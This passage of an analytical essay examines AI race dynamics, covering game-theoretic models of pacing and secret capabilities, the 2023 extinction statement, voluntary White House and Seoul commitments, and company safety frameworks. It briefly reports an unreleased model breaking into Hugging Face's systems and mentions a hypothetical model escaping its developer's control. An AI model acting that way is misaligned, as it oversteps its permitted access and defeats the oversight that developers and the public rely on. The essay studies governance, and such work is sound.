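where *λ*′ is how fast the hazard rises with capability. A hazard that is higher by the same amount at every level makes this fraction smaller, so the firm races for longer. It has less future profit to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. A warning that each new model adds to the danger should encourage restraint. A warning that the industry is already in grave danger, whatever it does next, could have the opposite effect.

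### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

The discussion so far has assumed that firms see each other's capabilities immediately, but real developers run models internally that the public hasn't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A capability becomes visible to the rival, earns a profit and adds to the risk only once the firm deploys it.

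A firm that has agreed to pace can now race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, and the rival cannot catch up because both are then at full speed. A longer lag makes this lead larger and cheating more tempting.

In the worked example, pacing cannot survive any lag when the hazard is below 0.1, and can survive any lag when it is 0.15 or higher. Between those values, the lag must be short enough, up to about six months at a hazard of 0.105 and about 2.4 years at 0.12. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing in the range where a public statement might otherwise have helped, especially when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

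Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest doing this through an embedded evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. This makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Two firms that start level and expect each other to race can still end up racing, however short the lag before each sees the other's progress, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

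This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that openness can be dangerous. Their teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information about rivals only to judge how close the race is. Because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, they can also use it to check whether a rival has broken an agreement. An evaluator who confirmed that a company was keeping to the agreed pace, without revealing how far ahead it was, might provide this benefit of openness with less of the danger. Tan sees a similar problem at the end of a race. Reliable monitoring would calm the players while both were far from success, but a player who learned that its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

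Faster monitoring can also discourage a firm from stopping before it sees its rival stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Firms can coordinate by all stopping at an agreed time, or by one stopping first and the other following when it finds out. Faster monitoring makes it safer to stop first, but it also tempts a firm to break an agreement to stop together, because it can keep racing until it sees the other stop.

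In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. The agreement to stop together works when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6. At delays between those two values, both firms race until disaster strikes. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, though a larger one could make them better, at least between firms that trust each other this little.

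### More firms, different beliefs and safety research

Real races have more than two competitors, and one firm that keeps racing is enough to take the technology into danger. In the shared-loss example, a firm needed to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. With three rivals deciding independently, it would need to be about 95 per cent sure of each to be 86 per cent sure that all three would hold back. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' table, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent when all capabilities are known. But they also found that extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

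Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that, with perfect monitoring, their argument for stopping extends to any number of firms. Once the danger is high enough that a firm left racing alone would stop, each firm can stop knowing that the others will see it and follow. But the argument requires every firm to see every other firm's decision immediately and to be certain that all of them are rational.

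The assumption that everyone knows the hazard is harder to defend. Suppose that in the worked example one firm puts the hazard at 0.20 and the other puts it at 0.05. The second firm sees no reason to slow down, whatever the first does. If the two are level, the worried firm can't lower the risk by slowing down, because its rival would take the technology past the threshold on its own. The least worried developer at the frontier would then set the speed for everyone. A warning would therefore do more good by convincing the sceptics than by winning further support from developers who are already worried.

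The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also know exactly where the danger begins and can advance along its edge. Fudenberg and Koh explain in the companion paper that a known hazard can represent an unknown threshold, but only if the firms agree on the odds, which AI developers do not. The students in Magdeburg had been told the odds and still fell short when the range of possible thresholds was wide.

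Finally, the model assumes that neither firm can affect how fast safety advances, but in reality developers do much of the safety research themselves. Since faster safety progress favours pacing, doing more of this research could make an agreement easier to keep, but the firm that pays for it shares the benefit with its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a related problem in their model, where the race becomes more dangerous the more the overall risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's.

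Slowing down could speed up safety research if companies moved staff and computing power to it, or hold it back if researchers had fewer advanced models to study. In the worked example, if pacing raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.75, it would be worth 6.7 to each firm and would beat joint racing at any hazard above 0.05. If pacing lowered *g* to 0.25, it would be worth 4 and would beat joint racing only at a hazard above 0.15. A developer that calls for a slowdown could therefore strengthen its case by saying what safety work it would do with the extra time and by letting rivals use the results.

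## The 2023 extinction statement and the promises to the White House

On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. This brought AI developers closer to the shared knowledge that the race models assume. The companies' conduct over the next year and a half is the first large test of whether such a warning leads to coordinated precautions.

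Others had already asked developers to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California, include one on avoiding races, under which teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". By the institute's account, at least 90 per cent of participants supported each principle, but this one specified no standards and no way to check them. In March 2023, the institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers, and governments were to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but few of them worked at the leading labs, and no pause followed. Six months later,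 Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

### A danger without a precaution

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a nonprofit, wanted the statement to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took them seriously.

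Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", while many expressed concern in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Those who did were in much the same position as the students who each knew that the instructor would be late. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact (Center for AI Safety, 2023, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*), so readers had little reason to doubt they were genuine.

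The Statement probably revealed less about the three chief executives than about the other signatories. Sam Altman had been warning about AI in public since 2015, and two weeks before the Statement he told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". Rivals already knew that he said such things, but in May they learned that three competing chief executives would sign the same sentence.

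Chief executives Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer. Elon Musk had signed the pause letter but did not sign the Statement, although two co-founders of his company xAI did. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Two weeks later, Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

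The industry's agreement and disagreement about the warning were therefore both public. A developer that took the warning seriously could see that a rich competitor did not, and in the race models, one unworried firm at the frontier is enough to keep everyone in danger.

The Statement also named no precautions. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. Another reason, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, was that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Altman, who had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance", signed the Statement, which was much shorter and did not call for a pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail attracted company leaders because it left their options open.

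The pause letter proposed an action, named a model to measure it against and called for verification, but the heads of the leading labs didn't sign it. They did sign the Statement, which contained no commitment that rivals could verify. Mostaque signed the Statement and, as Kahn (2023) reported, the pause letter, so the two positions were compatible.

Some signatories had proposals of their own. A week before the Statement, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues called for cooperation among the leading developers and an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman also supported government licences for the most advanced models. But signing the Statement did not commit the other signatories to these proposals.

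### Eight promises to the government

The US government obtained more definite promises seven weeks later. On 21 July, it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, 2023, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*). Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

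*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored all 16 companies. The table gives the average score for each of the eight commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts probe major new models for dangers, such as help with making biological weapons | 35% |
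| Information sharing | Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and join a forum for common standards | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and leaks | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Content provenance | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
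| Public reporting | Publish the capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations of major new models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Prioritise work on problems such as bias, privacy and harm to children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

None of the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) required a company to slow down, or to stop if a test found something alarming. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any already released. This exempted GPT-4 and any later model that only matched it. For the companies that signed in September, the government changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, so these commitments also covered new models from companies behind the frontier. All the commitments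 were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

No company made its promise conditional on what its rivals did. A company could carry out most of the measures alone, including testing its own models and guarding its own weights. Sixteen companies doing this would be safer than none, but they would be taking similar steps separately. Sharing information and agreeing on a technical standard for marking AI-generated content require at least two companies.

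### A forum for rivals

Five days after the first commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. Each had just promised the White House that it would establish or join such a forum. Anthropic (2023) and the other founders said they would support safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and encourage beneficial uses of AI. They planned a public library of tests and "trusted, secure mechanisms" for exchanging information about risks.

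Members had to develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects. The founders did not agree to limit what they built, and they announced no penalty for members that neglected safety. Confino (2023) reported a concern that companies might use their influence to get lax rules that they had virtually written themselves.

The Forum was still the industry's nearest thing to a coordinated precaution in 2023. By sharing tests and warnings about newly discovered dangers, companies can each do something they could not do alone. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, so a company could evidently see some value in membership without fearing extinction. That is encouraging for cooperation on testing, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a limit on their pace of development.

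### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company received a point if its published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using evidence from before the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

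The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13 per cent.

The highest average, 92 per cent for content provenance, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent, still the highest for any commitment. The lowest average was for model-weight security. Wang and colleagues give it as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because they score Palantir at zero in the text but give it full marks in the table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security but not disclosed it, since a detailed description could help a thief.

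The individual indicators show more about coordination than the averages do. Nine companies had shared non-public information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum for sharing information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. In contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and a company with a product to sell would presumably have reported its capabilities without any promise.

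Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41 per cent. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the September group averaged 45 per cent. These are nearly the same finding, because six of the first seven signatories were the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent. The Forum may have helped its members by publishing guidance, or it may have attracted companies that already did most of what the White House wanted.

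Signing the extinction statement did not reliably predict a company's score. Inflection and Stability AI, whose chief executives both signed it, each scored 37 per cent, while Meta, whose leaders rejected the warning, scored 67 per cent. Company size may explain much of the difference, since a large company has more staff to run safety programmes and write about them.

A more basic objection is that the scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A careful but secretive company could score badly. A company could also earn a point while doing something that undermined the promise. Meta received one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though its end-to-end encryption prevents detection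 of child sexual exploitation. An average of 53 per cent therefore doesn't mean the companies kept about half their promises.

### What the chemical industry's promises changed

To judge whether the promises changed the companies' conduct, a researcher needs some idea of what the companies would have done without them, as well as a record of what they did. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, had a way to estimate this when they studied an earlier set of promises by the American chemical industry.

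In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme had over 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

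Most chemical firms did not belong to the association, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. The law also required large plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined.

| | King and Lenox | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies studied | About 1,500 chemical firms, of which 130 to 160 were members | The 16 companies that signed |
| Comparison group | Firms that had not joined | None |
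| What they measured | Toxic emissions | Evidence of compliance in public documents |
| Where the data came from | Reports required by law | Whatever the companies chose to publish |
| Period | 1987 to 1996, beginning before the programme | A single score, using evidence up to the end of 2024 |

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated the pollution expected from a plant of a given size and type, so they could track whether each firm was cleaner or dirtier than its peers over time. Members started out dirtier than comparable firms. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members and possibly more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that the study found no sign of a benefit.

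Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old rate. Someone who looked only at the members could easily have credited Responsible Care with their progress, because the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped more outside the association than inside it, perhaps by drawing public attention to the firms that hadn't joined.

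The AI scores can't show whether the promises to the White House changed what companies did, or whether any company acted because it expected its rivals to do the same. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models just as thoroughly if it had promised nothing.

A partial remedy would be to also score developers that did not sign, such as xAI and Mistral AI, and every company's conduct before July 2023. The comparison would still need care because companies choose whether to sign. Heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, whereas the first companies to sign the White House commitments may already have been the most careful. A public promise could also put pressure on companies that had not made it, as may have happened in the chemical industry, which would make the promise look less effective than it was.

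King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions for Responsible Care's poor results. They contrast the program with an industry body for nuclear power that another researcher credited with reducing the risk of accidents. That body had fewer companies to manage, and they competed less. It could also turn to a government regulator, which once ordered a shutdown after the body had done so. The White House commitments had no such enforcement, and didn't even require the annual self-assessment that chemical firms had to submit.

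There is one reason to expect AI companies to do better. King and Lenox point out that the chemical firms joined together to protect their reputation, which they could do by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. An AI company that believes its own warning also wants to avoid a disaster that would harm it directly, and publicity cannot prevent such a disaster. This difference disappears if the AI company, too, is mainly worried about its reputation.

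Publicising weak promises can also help strengthen them. By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, 2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the 2000 study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

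### Did the Statement lead to the promises?

Governments may well have found it easier to ask for safety measures after the heads of three leading developers compared their technology to nuclear war. The order of events makes this plausible. The White House commitments came seven weeks after the Statement. In November 2023, governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit signed a declaration on identifying and managing AI risks together. Six months later, companies made further commitments in Seoul.

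But the discussions had begun before the Statement. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had already met President Biden and Vice President Harris that May to talk about regulation, as Roose reported on the day the Statement came out. The White House document doesn't mention the Statement or extinction. It does include testing whether models can copy themselves, which is relevant to losing control of AI, but lists this alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and bias.

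Meta's participation is further evidence that the Statement was not essential to the commitments. Meta's leaders rejected the extinction warning in May and June, yet the company was among the first seven to make the commitments in July. The Statement may have given officials some political cover or added urgency to talks already under way. Crediting it with more would require evidence that it changed what officials asked for or what companies would accept.

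### Did warnings bring more companies into the race?

Critics suspected that the warnings had a commercial purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that apocalyptic talk about AI's power was good marketing for someone in Altman's position. LeCun later made a similar point about predictions of mass unemployment, telling people not to listen to chief executives because they had "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Fortune, 2026). If these critics are right, a public warning could make a race worse by persuading investors and rivals that the technology is worth having.

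The dates don't support this as an account of the Statement's own effect. Fast Company Middle East credits ChatGPT, released six months before the Statement, with setting off the race among companies that had been cautious. Musk was also reportedly backing a ChatGPT competitor before the Statement, soon after he signed the pause letter. Meta released Llama 2 for free commercial use after the Statement, in July 2023, but its leaders had dismissed the warnings, so they can hardly have been racing because they believed them.

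The argument is stronger over a longer period. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others the following year. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". At least some of the people who warned earliest about the danger went on to build the technology. This fits Tan's "saviour premium", in which a developer speeds up because it trusts itself more than its rivals. Their example doesn't show that the warnings attracted anyone else to the field. The best evidence of that would be an account from a founder or investor who joined because of them.

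The Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that Altman had softened his warnings of extinction as OpenAI grew, and had begun to describe the arrival of far more powerful AI as "impressive but manageable". If the warnings had mainly been good marketing, one might expect him to have kept making them. His position on regulation had changed too. In May 2023, he urged senators to introduce federal licences for AI. Two years later, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

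## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy an AI system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. None of the earlier promises to the White House had obliged a company to stop if a test found something alarming.

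Each company was to decide when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that threshold, and publish the plan in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included Meta, whose leaders had dismissed the extinction warning, and Elon Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists companies from Asia and the Middle East, such as Samsung, China's Zhipu AI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

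The companies had acknowledged that some risks would be unacceptable and had named the precaution they would take. But because each company set its own threshold, two rivals could both keep the promise even if one stopped years before the other. At the same summit, 27 governments agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government. The frameworks that companies later published still used each company's own thresholds.

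### Who kept the first part of the promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed frameworks when they signed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares them. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. The count was still twelve in the December edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), although four more companies had by then joined the original 16 signatories. The table combines that edition with the list of missing frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

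| What the company had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| A framework with neither | Cohere |
| No framework for severe risks | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

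Nine companies published their first framework in the ten months after the summit, and the total did not grow in the nine months after that. This timing suggests that the deadline mattered, and it is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores. But only six of the 20 signatories had published conditions for stopping both development and deployment, as the Seoul promise implied they would. METR checked whether a framework contained such conditions, not how strict they were or whether the company would follow them.

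These conditions also do not limit how fast a company approaches a threshold. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that policies against releasing dangerous models might need to be paired with a policy on the pace of research, and it planned to produce one by mid-January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

The frameworks have had a larger effect through legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, credits them with serving as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks state law as well as risking its reputation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets such laws. But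 the Californian law still lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

### Two definitions of self-improvement

Like the hypothetical firms that could not agree on "dangerous self-improvement", OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), AI self-improvement reaches the "Critical" level if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if AI lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or for a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly comes from automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models would normally become nine times more capable in a year, by Anthropic's measure of scale,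 they would have to become 81 times more capable.

A developer whose progress had tripled because AI was doing the research would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's threshold for speed. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so self-improvement alone would not have triggered it.

Even one company can find its own definition hard to apply. Anthropic revised its threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. In an assessment dated the day before, it had concluded that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both can be true,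 as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, because the assessment covers a single model, while the statement to investors concerns where the company's research is heading.

Outsiders have even more trouble judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR had extensive non-public data when it examined the models Anthropic had in July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A rival developer without that access would know less.

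### What the frameworks allow if a rival is careless

Under the "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and provide evidence that they are stronger.

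Under the clause, OpenAI can lower the safeguards it requires, but it cannot call a dangerous model safe on the grounds that a rival has released a similar one. The standard for danger stays fixed because OpenAI's test for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

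Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, quoted in PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The requirement did not depend on what rivals did. Mengesha notes that Anthropic later allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without adequate ones.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that once AI can automate research, a developer make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive records of its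 AI development and reports that outsiders review.

Three further commitments depend on competitors:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead** with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards**, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
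- **If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard** that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

In April, Anthropic also clarified in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

The other three companies' commitments depend on rivals less explicitly. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 (METR's comparison uses the next version, 3.0) described some measures as recommendations for the industry, and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival released a model that offered the same help, Meta's would arguably no longer be unique, so Meta's obligations could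 loosen even without a clause about rivals. xAI described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so it has little need for such a clause.

### When everyone's promise depends on someone else

These clauses can be read as strategies in a game. Suppose two firms have each built a dangerous model and must decide, one after the other, whether to hold it back until its safeguards are ready. One kind of firm holds back *unless* it can confirm that its rival has not, while another kind holds back *only if* it can confirm that its rival has. The firm that goes first has no decision by its rival to confirm.

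| The firms' promises | The second firm cannot see what the first did | The second firm can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both "unless" | Both hold back | Both hold back |
| Both "only if" | Neither holds back | Neither holds back |
| One of each | Only the "unless" firm holds back | Both hold back if the "unless" firm goes first, and neither does if the "only if" firm goes first |

The two promises lead to the same action when a firm knows what its rival has done, but they differ when it doesn't, and a frontier developer seldom knows much about its rivals' unreleased models. A strict standard of proof then makes the firm more likely to do what it would have done anyway. OpenAI's clause is an "unless" promise, so requiring rigorous confirmation makes it harder for the company to relax its precautions. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is an "only if" promise, so requiring "strong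 evidence" about all of them makes it harder to trigger.

Adding rivals weakens both kinds. Suppose a firm has four rivals, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its safeguards. There is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will drop them, which could release an "unless" firm. Now suppose that all four are careful, and an "only if" firm has an 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence from each. It will get evidence from all four only 41 per cent of the time, so more often than not it will decline to match careful rivals.

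The clauses also have opposite effects on safeguards once they are triggered. Two firms that promised to match each other's safeguards would both adopt those of the stricter firm. If several firms had OpenAI's clause and one careless developer ignored it, the others could all relax their safeguards to just above that developer's level. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this. Suppose the careless release creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and three other developers each calculate that relaxing their safeguards would add one percentage point. Each could consider its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would raise the chance to 13 per cent.

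Anthropic's first two conditional promises together resemble the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader waits for its rival and both then advance safely. But Anthropic's promise to wait expires once the rival catches up. Restraint then continues only if the second promise applies, which requires evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Without that evidence, the leader will have given up its lead and the race can resume. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold, but this does not settle whether the first promise applies, because that promise also requires "clear evidence" that no competitor was close behind.

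A simpler problem with treating a framework as a strategy is that the company can rewrite it. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. It promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a rival may get no warning. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026 when it judged that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the judgement under the existing framework and said that Astra needed stronger safeguards. Rivals learn less from a promise about what a company will do at a threshold if the company is likely to revise the promise before reaching it.

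### The coordination gap

Mengesha, whose reading of the climate experiments was questionable, separately argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the frameworks concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how developers, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might escape a company's control but be unable to improve itself. The frameworks Mengesha examined had no explicit triggers or procedures for such a case, so the people responsible would have to discuss it for the first time during the emergency.

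Mengesha blames incentives for this gap. A company that prepares for emergencies pays the full cost, but everyone benefits. Vague plans also give a company more freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors. Other dangerous fields have found ways around this problem. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report signs of an outbreak within a set time, and a standard scale for nuclear accidents lets different organisations understand at once how serious an event is.

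For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose possible emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and the participants would rehearse them. A company with a good plan could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

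OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the diagnosis. One of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI responded by tightening its controls, pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and rewriting its framework. These were substantial steps, but OpenAI rewrote its rules only after the break-in. More than a month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* showed that the company was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it thought developers should have to produce before continuing such runs.

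The gap is also wider than Mengesha describes. Mengesha credits the frameworks with firm commitments to halt or withhold models that lack the required safeguards. But in February, Anthropic rewrote its framework to make much of its commitment conditional on what competitors do, so prevention now requires the kind of coordination that Mengesha wants for emergencies.

It is harder to judge whether a registry would fill the gap, because Mengesha relies on comparisons with other fields and nobody has tried a registry for AI. The nearest thing to a trial is the published frameworks, which contain if-then plans and which METR compares, though eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Companies have learned from each other's documents. OpenAI noted that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed OpenAI's criteria for deciding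 which risks to track. In these cases a method of assessment spread, which is easy for a company to adopt, but the companies have not adopted a common threshold.

In the game above, a registry would help most when one firm had made an "only if" promise and its rival had made the other kind, because the "only if" firm could see that its rival intended to hold back. If both firms filed "only if" plans, the registry would make it common knowledge that neither would go first. A regulator could still use that information to ask both to start on the same day.

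A bond would do more than disclosure alone, because a large enough one would make a firm hold back even if its rival raced. But a company could avoid the penalty by filing a plan with triggers it never expected to meet. Mengesha acknowledges that companies may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and proposes that the authority score plans for quality. To do so, the authority would need to know what makes a good trigger, and OpenAI and Anthropic differ on that.

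Mengesha replies to such objections that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions have to learn by practice. That is reasonable for emergency plans, which take little effort to write and do not require anyone to slow down. It is less convincing for expensive precautions, because the threshold experiments suggest that players may hold back even when they know exactly how much the others will contribute.

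### Would restraint hand the frontier to the careless?

Anthropic defended its rewrite by arguing that risk depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

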